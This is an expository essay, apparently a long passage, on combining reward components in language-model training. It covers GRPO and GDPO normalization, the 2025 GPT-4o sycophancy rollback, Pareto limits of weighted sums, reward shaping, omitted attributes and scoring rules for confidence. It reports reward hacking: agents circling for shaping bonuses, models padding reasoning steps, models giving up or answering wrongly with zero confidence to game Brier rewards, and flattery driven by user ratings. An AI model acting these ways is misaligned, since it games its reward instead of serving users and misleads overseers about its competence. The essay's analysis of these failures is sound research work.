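The main argument for GDPO is that GRPO discards information. In a group of two answers where one earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earned one reward or two. GDPO gives it twice the advantage if it earned two.

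GDPO also partly helps with the very hard problem in the first table. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and groups of 16, correctness has nearly 1.8 times the influence of brevity, up from a fifth under GRPO. The ratio is still far below the nine to one the designer set because most groups still contain no correct answer.

The final step can bring back the original problem. In a batch where no group contains a correct answer, the weighted scores are about ±0.1, and dividing them by their standard deviation of about 0.1 turns them back into about ±1. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) gives a formula for this enlargement when there is one component. If only M of the B groups in a batch contain any variation, the final step multiplies their advantages by √(B/M). For example, the advantages double when a quarter of the groups contain variation.

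GDPO usually did better than GRPO in experiments. On tool calling, it raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and its rate of correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, the gains were 1.7 and 0.6 percentage points. The table gives accuracy on AIME problems for the math experiments with the 4,000-token limit, with the share of overlong answers in brackets.

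| Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% (91.5%) | 23.1% (10.8%) | 29.4% (6.5%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% (85.6%) | 50.2% (2.1%) | 53.1% (0.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7% (71.3%) | 54.6% (2.5%) | 56.9% (0.1%) |

GDPO beat GRPO on both measures for all three models, but all three were still less accurate than before training. The lost accuracy may be worth the much shorter answers, but it means GDPO only partly prevented the length reward from displacing correctness. The two methods were closer on easier problems, and GRPO was slightly more accurate in several cases.

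Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple provide independent support in *BalCapRL* (2026). They trained models to describe images, scoring precision, completeness and language quality separately, and report that GDPO-style standardization worked better than GRPO. Their largest gains come from a full system that also adds new rewards and a length gate, so those gains do not measure the effect of standardization alone.

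### What standardization does not fix

Standardization makes the reward components vary equally, but it doesn't make them equally hard to earn. A model can still earn the reward for brevity every time by giving a short answer, while it usually earns nothing for attempting a hard problem. As a result, MO-GRPO collapsed in all four of Li and colleagues' math settings. It also did badly when they trained models to write fast programs. With the 60-millisecond limit, the smaller model's pass@4 was 0.148 under MO-GRPO, compared with 0.325 when trained on correctness alone. With the 3-millisecond limit, its pass@4 under MO-GRPO was 0.016.

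Li and colleagues' theorem about equal weights does not cover MO-GRPO, and their calculations show that MO-GRPO sometimes avoids the shortcut. In their three-action model, with attempts that succeed 90% of the time when the two rewards do not coincide, GRPO always ends with the shortcut. MO-GRPO can keep a policy that mostly attempts the problem if the chance of earning both rewards is above 18%. When that chance is 10%, MO-GRPO reaches the shortcut sooner than GRPO, after about 7,200 updates instead of 10,200. For attempts that succeed 80% of the time, the threshold rises to 49%, so this protection is weakest on hard problems, where a designer most needs it. Li and colleagues did not test GDPO, but with equal weights it differs from MO-GRPO only in its final batch step, which does not make the harder reward easier to earn.

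Standardizing can also reverse the designer's ranking of two answers, as *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) points out in rejecting GDPO. Suppose correctness has a weight of 1.0 and format 0.6, and in a group of 16 answers, eight are correct and 15 have the right format. The one badly formatted answer is correct, so its total reward is 1.0, compared with 0.6 for a well-formatted wrong answer. After standardization, the badly formatted answer's rare failure subtracts 3.87 × 0.6, leaving it with an advantage of −1.32 before the batch step, compared with −0.85 for the wrong answer.

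*Qwen-Planner-Agent* keeps the original sum and sets a minimum for the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose every answer in a group is correct, half of the answers are efficient, and efficiency has a weight of 0.1. The total reward then has a standard deviation of 0.05, and GRPO would scale the differences from the mean up to ±1. With a minimum of 0.4, they become ±0.125, and halving the efficiency weight halves them. The minimum applies only once the model succeeds often, so it does not help in groups with no correct answers.

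Dividing by a small standard deviation can also amplify noise. If a component varies only because its scoring is unreliable, the division turns the scoring errors into full-sized training signals. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the minimum error in GRPO's updates for a prompt is inversely proportional to the variance of that prompt's rewards. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) found that removing the division improved the quality and variety of a model's answers when a reward model supplied noisy, closely spaced scores, but made little difference when the rewards were rare and reliable. Both results concern division of the total reward. Standardizing each component could make the problem worse, because a noisy component would no longer stay small beside a reliable one.

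Verma's Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization is a different method from Liu and colleagues' GDPO, though it has the same abbreviation and also standardizes each reward component separately. Verma used it to train a search agent on five components: answer accuracy, support from sources, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Verma reports that none of the four versions beat the earlier system, which combined the components into one total with a correctness gate.

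Verma's explanation is that the components were correlated, so improving one made another worse. This is plausible for cost, since an agent that searches more thoroughly also spends more. Verma also thinks that standardization diluted the accuracy signal. With five uncorrelated components of equal weight, accuracy would correlate at only 0.45 with the advantage. But one run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the attempts are weak evidence against standardization in general. They also did not test Liu and colleagues' algorithm.

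### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of a change in reward influence comes from OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began to withdraw it three days later.

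OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explained that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals, and that the update had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they reduced the effect of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

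Adding a reward component can weaken the primary signal's influence even if no one lowers that signal's weight. Suppose a reward has one component, and the designer adds a second, uncorrelated one with the same weight and standard deviation. Under GRPO, the first component's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. If the two components conflict, with a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.5. OpenAI acknowledges that user ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, so they may well conflict with a signal that discourages flattery.

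But OpenAI did not publish the weights, the training algorithm or any measurement of each signal's influence, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The case therefore supports the idea that adding one reward can weaken another, but it is not evidence that normalization was responsible. The new ratings might have produced the same behavior in a plain weighted sum.

OpenAI's tests before release did not stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI put more weight on the positive results from users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, and the user results were poorly suited to detecting it because they depended on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal had encouraged.

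After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it was adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user tests look good, and to give more weight to expert testers' judgment. It also planned to let volunteers try some models early. In its first statement, OpenAI promised better training techniques too, but it did not commit in either statement to measuring how much each reward signal influences training.

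## Faults that no choice of weights removes

A designer who controls every effective weight exactly can still get the wrong behavior. Adding scores together rules out some trade-offs, whatever the weights are. An agent can collect rewards for progress by going in circles. A property the designer left out has a weight of zero, however carefully the designer sets the other weights.

### Trade-offs that a weighted sum never selects

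One policy dominates another if it scores at least as well on every component and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Along the front, a designer can gain on one component only by giving up some of another.

Suppose a model could follow any of three policies, and the designer scores each on correctness and brevity. The last four columns give the weighted total at different weights, with the weight on correctness listed first.

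| Policy | Correct | Brief | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.49 / 0.51 | 0.51 / 0.49 | 0.70 / 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.340 | 0.492 | 0.508 | 0.660 |
| Balanced | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| Terse | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.660 | 0.508 | 0.492 | 0.340 |

None of the three policies dominates another, so all are on the Pareto front. A designer who wants a reasonable amount of both properties would choose the balanced policy, but it never has the highest weighted total. A model that tossed a coin before each answer to decide whether to be thorough or terse would average 0.50 on both components, compared with the balanced policy's 0.45. Its total would always be midway between those of the two extreme policies, so at least one of them scores at least as high as the coin-tossing model and therefore higher than the balanced policy.

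Mathematicians call such a front non-convex because it bends inward between the extremes. If the balanced policy had scored 0.60 on both components, the front would bulge outward, and the balanced policy would win for any correctness weight between 0.375 and 0.625 (with the two weights summing to 1).

The table also shows the best policy jumping from being right 10% of the time at a correctness weight of 0.49 to 90% of the time at 0.51. A designer who makes this small increase to fix a few wrong answers gets a very different model. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) describes this as a general problem with weighted sums, where small changes in the weights can drastically change behavior after retraining.

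A KL penalty makes the jump less abrupt. In theory, if the penalty has a coefficient of 0.01 and the reference model is thorough and terse equally often, the trained model is thorough about 17% of the time at a weight of 0.49 and 83% of the time at 0.51. But the model then alternates between the two extremes and gives almost no balanced answers.

Engineers knew about the limits of weighted sums long before anyone used them to train language models. Das and Dennis (1997), in *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives*, examined them as a standard technique for finding the Pareto front of a design problem. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested weighted sums on small reinforcement learning problems and found that they had difficulty finding solutions in the non-convex parts of the front and lost some solutions found earlier in training.

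### How much this matters for language models

The fault matters only if the components conflict, and sometimes they don't. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes a search for better harnesses, the software that surrounds a language model and manages its work. On one benchmark, the search had two undominated harnesses in its early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives, so any positive weights would have selected it.

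In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that fixed weights cannot find the best trade-offs in language-model training, because the Pareto front is non-convex. They trained Qwen3-8B on math problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. The table shows their GRPO results, averaged over the undominated versions of the model from each run.

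| Weights (accuracy, conciseness, clarity) | Accuracy | Tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2% | 701 | 0.962 |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7% | 650 | 0.970 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25, with dynamic scaling | 85.0% | 619 | 0.970 |

Halving the weight on accuracy slightly improved all three measures. These two runs show no trade-off between the measures, so they can't show that no choice of weights can reach some part of a trade-off.

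The dynamic scaling in the last row is also weak evidence. It multiplies the whole reward by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest version of the model has extended the front. The factor is the same for every answer in a group, so it leaves the ratios between the weights unchanged, and GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation cancels it. The improvement therefore did not come from reaching trade-offs that weighted sums miss. Lu and colleagues' other method changes the ratios during training and also beat fixed weights, but faster learning could explain that.

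So the mathematical limit is certain, but how often it affects language models is still unclear.

### Scoring the worst shortfall

A designer can avoid this limit by replacing the sum with the Chebyshev rule, which scores each policy by its largest weighted shortfall from the best available score on any component. The policy with the smallest such shortfall wins. In the example, the best available score is 0.90 on both components. With equal weights of 1, the thorough and terse policies each fall short by 0.80 on one component, while the balanced policy falls short by at most 0.45 and wins.

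*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three undominated decision rules. A weighted sum can find only two of them, while a version of the Chebyshev rule finds all three. The Chebyshev rule is less reliable in experiments. In *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, it did substantially better than weighted sums but still missed some solutions. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) reports similar results for a smoothed version, which had trouble with fronts that were both non-convex and broken into separate pieces.

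The largest-shortfall rule is also harder to use in training. The example applies it to a policy's average scores, but GRPO scores one answer at a time. If each of the two components scores 0 or 1, an answer's largest shortfall is 0 when it earns both and 1 otherwise. Minimizing that shortfall is the same as rewarding the lower of the two scores, and that reward did not stop the collapse in Li and colleagues' brevity experiments.

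### Mixing two policies

A simpler solution, suggested by the coin toss, is to train a thorough policy and a terse one and choose between them at random. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) credits Vamplew and colleagues with showing in 2009 that such mixtures are enough to construct the whole Pareto front when a designer accepts random policies. For one class of problems, *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that a mixture of two neighboring policies on the front needs to randomize in at most one situation.

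The designer has to choose the mixture deliberately, because the weighted sum gives no reason to prefer it. At equal weights, the thorough policy, the terse policy and every mixture of them earn 0.50. At any other weights, either the thorough policy or the terse policy earns the most.

A mixture is a good solution only for someone who cares about the average. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter whose employer lets early days make up for late ones. If the employer fines every late arrival, a good average doesn't help. They also point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine, and that nobody should accept a policy with some chance of opening a dam's gates and draining the reservoir, however well it does otherwise.

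A person who asks a language model one question is in a similar position. Only 10% of the thorough policy's answers are brief, so at most 10% are both correct and brief. The same limit applies to the terse policy, since only 10% of its answers are correct, and it therefore applies to any mixture of the two. Under the balanced policy, up to 45% of answers could be both correct and brief.

No weights on correctness and brevity alone can make the balanced policy score highest, so a designer who wants both properties in the same answer must add a third component that rewards only answers with both. If correctness and brevity each have a weight of 0.5, and all of the balanced policy's correct answers are brief, that policy scores highest once the third component's weight exceeds 1/7.

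### Rewards for going in circles

When a task gives a reward only at the end, a model may have to succeed by luck before it can learn anything. Designers therefore often add rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point, because it earned reward whenever it headed toward the goal and lost none when it headed away.

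Klassen (2016) gives a numerical version in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Every step has a reward of −1, reaching the goal adds 100, and each step in the right direction adds a bonus of 3. A step forward therefore yields 2 and a step back yields −1, so going forward and back yields 1. Another round trip always adds to the total, so the agent never has a reason to finish.

In this example, the round trip would lower the total reward if the bonus were below 2. But if steps carry no penalty, circling raises the total reward at any positive bonus. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, multiplying a reward that arrives t steps later by γᵗ, where γ is slightly below 1. Circling for a small enough bonus is then worth less than reaching the goal, but how small it must be depends on the loops available and the distance to the goal. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024)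 call such balancing tricky in practice. They describe a soccer robot that is rewarded for getting the ball and learns to vibrate against it without ever trying to score.

### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of progress reward that avoids the problem at any weight. The designer gives every state s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from s to the next state s′ is

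F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Without discounting, γ is 1 and the bonus is simply the rise in potential. If three positions on the way to the goal have potentials of 0, 3 and 6, each step forward earns 3 and each step back costs 3. Around any loop that starts and ends at s₀, the payments are

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

because every potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

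*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states that payments around a loop always cancel exactly, but this is true only without discounting. With γ = 0.9, a two-step loop from a state with a potential of −10 earns 0.81 × (−10) + 10 = 1.9. The best policy still doesn't change, because taking the loop doesn't increase the total bonus. Going straight to a goal with a potential of zero earns a bonus of 10. An agent that takes the loop first earns 1.9, then a bonus discounted to 8.1, which also totals 10.

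The discounted bonuses along a path of T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀) for every path, so the bonuses cannot change which policy is best. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) stresses this condition for tasks of limited length. If a designer ignores it, an agent that runs out of time close to the goal keeps most of the bonus for getting there.

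The potential does not have to be accurate. A bad one can slow down learning, but it leaves the best policy the same. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the total reward the agent can still expect from a state. For example, in a grid where each step costs 1 and attempted moves succeed about 80% of the time, a reasonable estimate is the distance to the goal divided by −0.8, so a square ten steps away has a potential of −12.5. Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. (Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless too.)

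### The comparison with a Dutch book

A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees a loss to whoever offers the odds. Suppose a bookmaker offers odds of 2.10 on both horses in a two-horse race. A customer who stakes 100 on each pays 200 and collects 210 whichever horse wins. The implied probabilities add up to 0.95, and any total below 1 allows the customer a sure profit.

A reward loop has similar arithmetic, though the comparison is our own. In both cases the payoffs are inconsistent with each other, so the customer can profit without knowing anything about horses, and the policy can earn reward without getting any closer to the goal. A bookmaker can avoid a Dutch book by deriving all the odds from one set of probabilities and subtracting a margin, and a designer can likewise avoid reward loops by deriving all the progress rewards from one potential. Neither the probabilities nor the potential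 has to be correct. Odds based on wrong probabilities can still lose money to a skilled bettor, but they don't guarantee anyone a profit.

The loop is the more expensive mistake, because a hand-set reward pays the same amount on every pass.

### Loops in language-model training

Some designers now use systems such as Eureka and Text2Reward, in which a language model writes the reward function. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) points out that neither system restricts its rewards to the potential-based form, so a bad reward can change the best policy. It recommends using potentials unless the designer can justify something more general. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own generated rewards can also change the best policy, for the same reason. A bonus for each step is riskier than a one-time bonus for a milestone, because it can favor longer attempts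 or delay finishing. A one-time bonus can't be collected repeatedly, but it can still change which behavior is best.

A model that writes text never returns to exactly the same state, because the text keeps getting longer. But if a scoring model rewards each step of the written reasoning, similar steps can earn similar rewards repeatedly. Ten steps that score 0.6 each add up to 6, and twenty such steps add up to 12, even if the last ten contribute nothing. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports that adding up step scores is a main cause of this kind of reward hacking, and that using the lowest future score instead substantially reduces it. In the example, the lowest score is 0.6 for both ten and twenty steps.

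Potential-based shaping has no effect on the basic form of GRPO, which gives each answer a single total reward. All the answers in a group start from the same prompt, so without discounting, the shaping bonuses change every total by the same −Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean cancels that change. Shaping can help only if the algorithm assigns credit to individual steps.

### Components the designer left out

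A designer who leaves a property out of the reward is more exposed than a bookmaker who offers no odds on a result. The bookmaker takes no risk on that result, but the policy can sacrifice the omitted property without losing reward. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm this can do.

In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all increase forever. The person gives a robot a reward that depends on only some of them, and the robot keeps improving the world by that measure.

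Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose that diversity and well-being start high, that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system treats the two rewarded attributes alike and the two omitted ones alike.

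| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 18.8 |
| Best point | 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the incomplete reward raises the true value at first, because the system starts with too little revenue and engagement. Once the true value peaks, further gains in revenue and engagement lower it. Changing their weights doesn't prevent this, because any positive weights end with diversity and well-being at zero, where the true value is at most 14.1.

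This is an instance of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem. If the optimization settles at a state, every attribute omitted from the reward is at its minimum there. If one were not, the robot could reduce it a little further and use the freed resources to increase its reward.

A second theorem gives two conditions under which optimization eventually pushes the true value below any given level, however low, whichever attributes the reward includes and whatever algorithm the robot uses. The first is that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. This holds, for example, if further gains in each attribute become less and less valuable relative to the resources they use. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

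The theorems apply only when the omitted attribute competes with the rewarded ones for resources. If a designer rewards correct answers and forgets about spelling, the model may lose nothing by continuing to spell well. The theorems also describe the result of unlimited optimization, whereas real training stops, often with a KL penalty keeping the model near its starting point. As the example shows, stopping early can leave the designer better off than before.

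### Remedies for omitted components

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a remedy in which the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, provided the reward values the included attributes correctly. They acknowledge that this is hard when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown. The restriction can also prevent useful changes. In the example, all resources are already in use at the start, so holding diversity and well-being constant would rule out any improvement.

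The person can also revise the reward regularly. This guarantees nothing if the robot may waste resources, because it could destroy much of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in reward. The only safe choice then is to switch it off immediately. But if the robot gives up omitted attributes only when this helps it earn reward, the person can guarantee some improvement by rewarding the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of resources. In the example, those are revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, when the person should stop. The guarantee holds only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in.

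Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state. In each round, the person rewards only the attributes that currently add the most and the least value per unit of resources, and the robot holds the others fixed.

All of this requires the person to know how much the omitted attributes matter, and people can often recognize a bad result when they see it, even if they failed to anticipate it. Hayes and colleagues imagine a system that controls city traffic and treats pollution as a single objective. Someone looks at a map of the results, sees high pollution around a school, and splits the objective in two, one for the city as a whole and one for sensitive places such as schools and hospitals.

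## Payoffs for uncertain answers and rarely detected cheating

A model that is unsure of an answer can guess or say it doesn't know, and a model that can't solve a problem can fail honestly or cheat. Which choice earns more reward depends on how likely the guess is to be right or the cheating to be detected. The payoffs are almost literally betting odds, so a designer can calculate in advance which risks they make worthwhile.

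### When guessing pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t), where the designer chooses t between 0 and 1. A model with a chance p of being right can expect to earn

p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive only if p is greater than t, so t is the confidence above which answering pays. With t = 0.75, an error costs 3. A model with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 on average by answering, and a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2. In betting terms, the model stakes t/(1 − t) to win 1. The decimal odds are 1/t, and the implied probability is t.

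Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding this scoring rule to the instructions for each test question. (They give the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the formula gives 3.) Most tests instead score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, which sets t to 0. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is then never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. At least one possible response must have some chance of being correct (a birthday picked at random is right about one time in 365), while abstaining always earns nothing.

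"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, even though it was told to answer only if it knew. The paper also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how much the penalty matters. They gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 factual questions in the SimpleQA test. The last column is calculated from their figures.

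| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Average score if errors cost 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −0.05 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but any penalty above about 0.08 for a wrong answer reverses the ranking. GPT-5-mini also knew at least as much, since it got 21.8% right when both models were instructed to always guess, compared with 20.2% for o4-mini.

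Telling models the scoring rule helps, but they still guess too often. When the instructions stated a rule equivalent to a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, GPT-5's average score under that rule rose from 0.05 to 0.18. At penalties of 3 and 9, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all scored below zero, so each would have done better by never answering.

### Training a model to follow a threshold

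A designer can use the same payoffs as a training reward. A fixed penalty teaches a single threshold, but a doctor may want answers only above 90% confidence, while someone at a quiz wants a guess. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore tried to train a single model to handle every threshold. For each training question, the method drew a threshold t at random, stated it in the prompt and set the penalty to match. The trained model's refusal and hallucination rates stayed about the same whatever threshold the prompt stated.

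*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the penalty in any group with only two reward levels. Most groups in the paper's training had only one or two reward levels.

He and colleagues removed the division, but then the highest thresholds threatened to dominate training, because the penalty is 9 at t = 0.9 and 99 at t = 0.99. They therefore multiplied all three payoffs by (1 − t)^b. The expected reward for answering becomes

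(1 − t)^(b − 1) · (p − t)

which is still positive only when p exceeds t. With b = 1, a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one costs t, so no payoff is larger than 1.

The value of b rose gradually from 0 to 1 during training. With b fixed at 0, the share of abstentions fluctuated sharply, and with b fixed at 1, the model hardly distinguished between thresholds, even though both values give the same break-even probability.

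With the gradual schedule, raising the stated threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased a 4-billion-parameter model's abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. The accuracy of its remaining answers rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% requested. The model did worst on SimpleQA's obscure facts, where its accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below targets that averaged 45%. When required to answer every question, it was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 58.2% for a model trained only on correctness, so learning to abstain reduced its accuracy only slightly.

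### Paying for honest confidence

A model can also output a numerical confidence, s, with its answer. A scoring rule assigns a score based on s and whether the answer was right. The rule is proper if setting s to the true chance that the answer is right gives the highest expected score, and strictly proper if every other value of s gives a lower one.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a meteorological journal in 1950. As a reward, it is −(1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. If the true chance of being right is p, the expected reward is

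−p(1 − s)² − (1 − p)s² = −(s − p)² − p(1 − p)

The stated confidence s appears only in the term (s − p)², which is smallest when s = p. A model with a 70% chance of being right loses 0.21 on average if it states 0.7, 0.25 if it states 0.9, and 0.30 if it states 1. A rule that penalized the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would not be proper, because the same model would lose 0.42 on average by stating 0.7 but only 0.30 by stating 1.

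However, the remaining term, −p(1 − p), is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn the highest possible Brier reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer and honestly reporting a confidence of 0.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) fixes this by adding a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The expected reward for an honest model becomes p − p(1 − p), or p², which rises with p. The model earns the most by giving its best answer and stating its true confidence.

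This works only if the Brier score doesn't have too much weight. With a weight of k, an honest model expects

p − k·p(1 − p)

If k = 2, this is negative whenever p is below 50%, so the model gets more reward by giving up on harder questions. In general, giving up gets more reward when p is below 1 − 1/k, and it never does if k is 1 or less. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives the model's accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some of which the researchers had removed.

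| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness + Brier score | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Doubling the weight on the Brier score cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions and by more than half on the hard ones, where giving up most often earns the higher reward. Under rewards that favor giving up, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. The doubled weight reduced accuracy to almost zero on one set of math problems but made little difference on another, even though the model solved only about 32% of the hardest problems in that second set.

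Tan and colleagues also prove that safe confidence rewards are closely related to the answering threshold. Suppose the designer offers a bet at every threshold t from 0 to 1. Each bet pays 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong. A model that states a confidence of s accepts every bet with a threshold below s. Together, these bets pay 2s − s² for a right answer, which equals 1 − (1 − s)², and lose s² for a wrong one. This is the reward that Damani and colleagues use. A model accepts losing bets if it overstates its confidence and turns down profitable ones if it understates it.

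### Training confidence as a bet

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes stated confidence, s, as the size of a bet. Its reward is the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, which gives ln(s) for a right answer and ln(1 − s) for a wrong one.

Suppose a bettor splits all their money between "right" and "wrong" in the proportions s and 1 − s, at decimal odds of 2.00 on each. Their money is multiplied by 2s if the answer is right and by 2(1 − s) if it is wrong. The logarithm of this multiplier equals the reward plus a constant, so the best stated confidence also makes the bettor's money grow fastest, which is the aim of the Kelly rule.

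Used alone, the logarithmic score also rewards deliberate errors, and it reduced accuracy to almost zero in Tan and colleagues' experiments. Bani-Harouni and colleagues avoid this by fixing each answer before the model states its confidence and training only the confidence.

The table compares their method with an untrained model, and Damani and colleagues' method with a model trained only on correctness. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence.

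| Method and test | Calibration error, comparison model | Calibration error, trained model | Accuracy, comparison model | Accuracy, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarding Doubt, trivia | 0.35 | 0.02 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Rewarding Doubt, medical questions | 0.45 | 0.11 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Rewarding Doubt, common-sense questions | 0.28 | 0.29 | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Beyond Binary Rewards, document questions | 0.37 | 0.03 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
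| Beyond Binary Rewards, six other tests | 0.46 | 0.21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |

Both methods greatly reduced calibration error on the kind of question used in training, with almost no loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to other tests. When the model trained on trivia was tested on medical and common-sense questions, its calibration improved on only one of the two.

Low calibration error can also be uninformative. A model that gets 63% of answers right and gives every answer 63% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help tell right answers from wrong ones. Bani-Harouni and colleagues also report how often a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one. On trivia, this rate rose from 59% to 86% (chance would be 50%).

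### When a bettor can change the stake

A proper scoring rule makes honesty the best strategy only if the person or model being scored cannot change the size of the bet afterward. A forum post, *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm*, gives an invented example. Artem thinks the chance of rain is 80% and Baani thinks it is 60%. They agree to bet up to $10 at odds based on the average of their stated beliefs. If Artem is honest, he risks $10 to win $4.29 and expects to gain $1.43. If he waits for Baani's number and then claims to believe 65%, he risks $10 to win $6 and expects to gain $2.80.

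The Even Odds algorithm removes this incentive by adjusting the stakes as well as the odds. If one person states a probability of p, the other states a lower probability of q, and the maximum stake is d dollars, the first person puts in d(p² − q²) and the second puts in d((1 − q)² − (1 − p)²). The loser pays the difference between their Brier scores, multiplied by d.

| Artem's claim | Artem risks | Artem can win | His expected gain |
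|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (honest) | $2.80 | $1.20 | $0.40 |
| 65% | $0.63 | $0.38 | $0.18 |
| 65%, then stakes multiplied by 4.48 | $2.80 | $1.68 | $0.78 |

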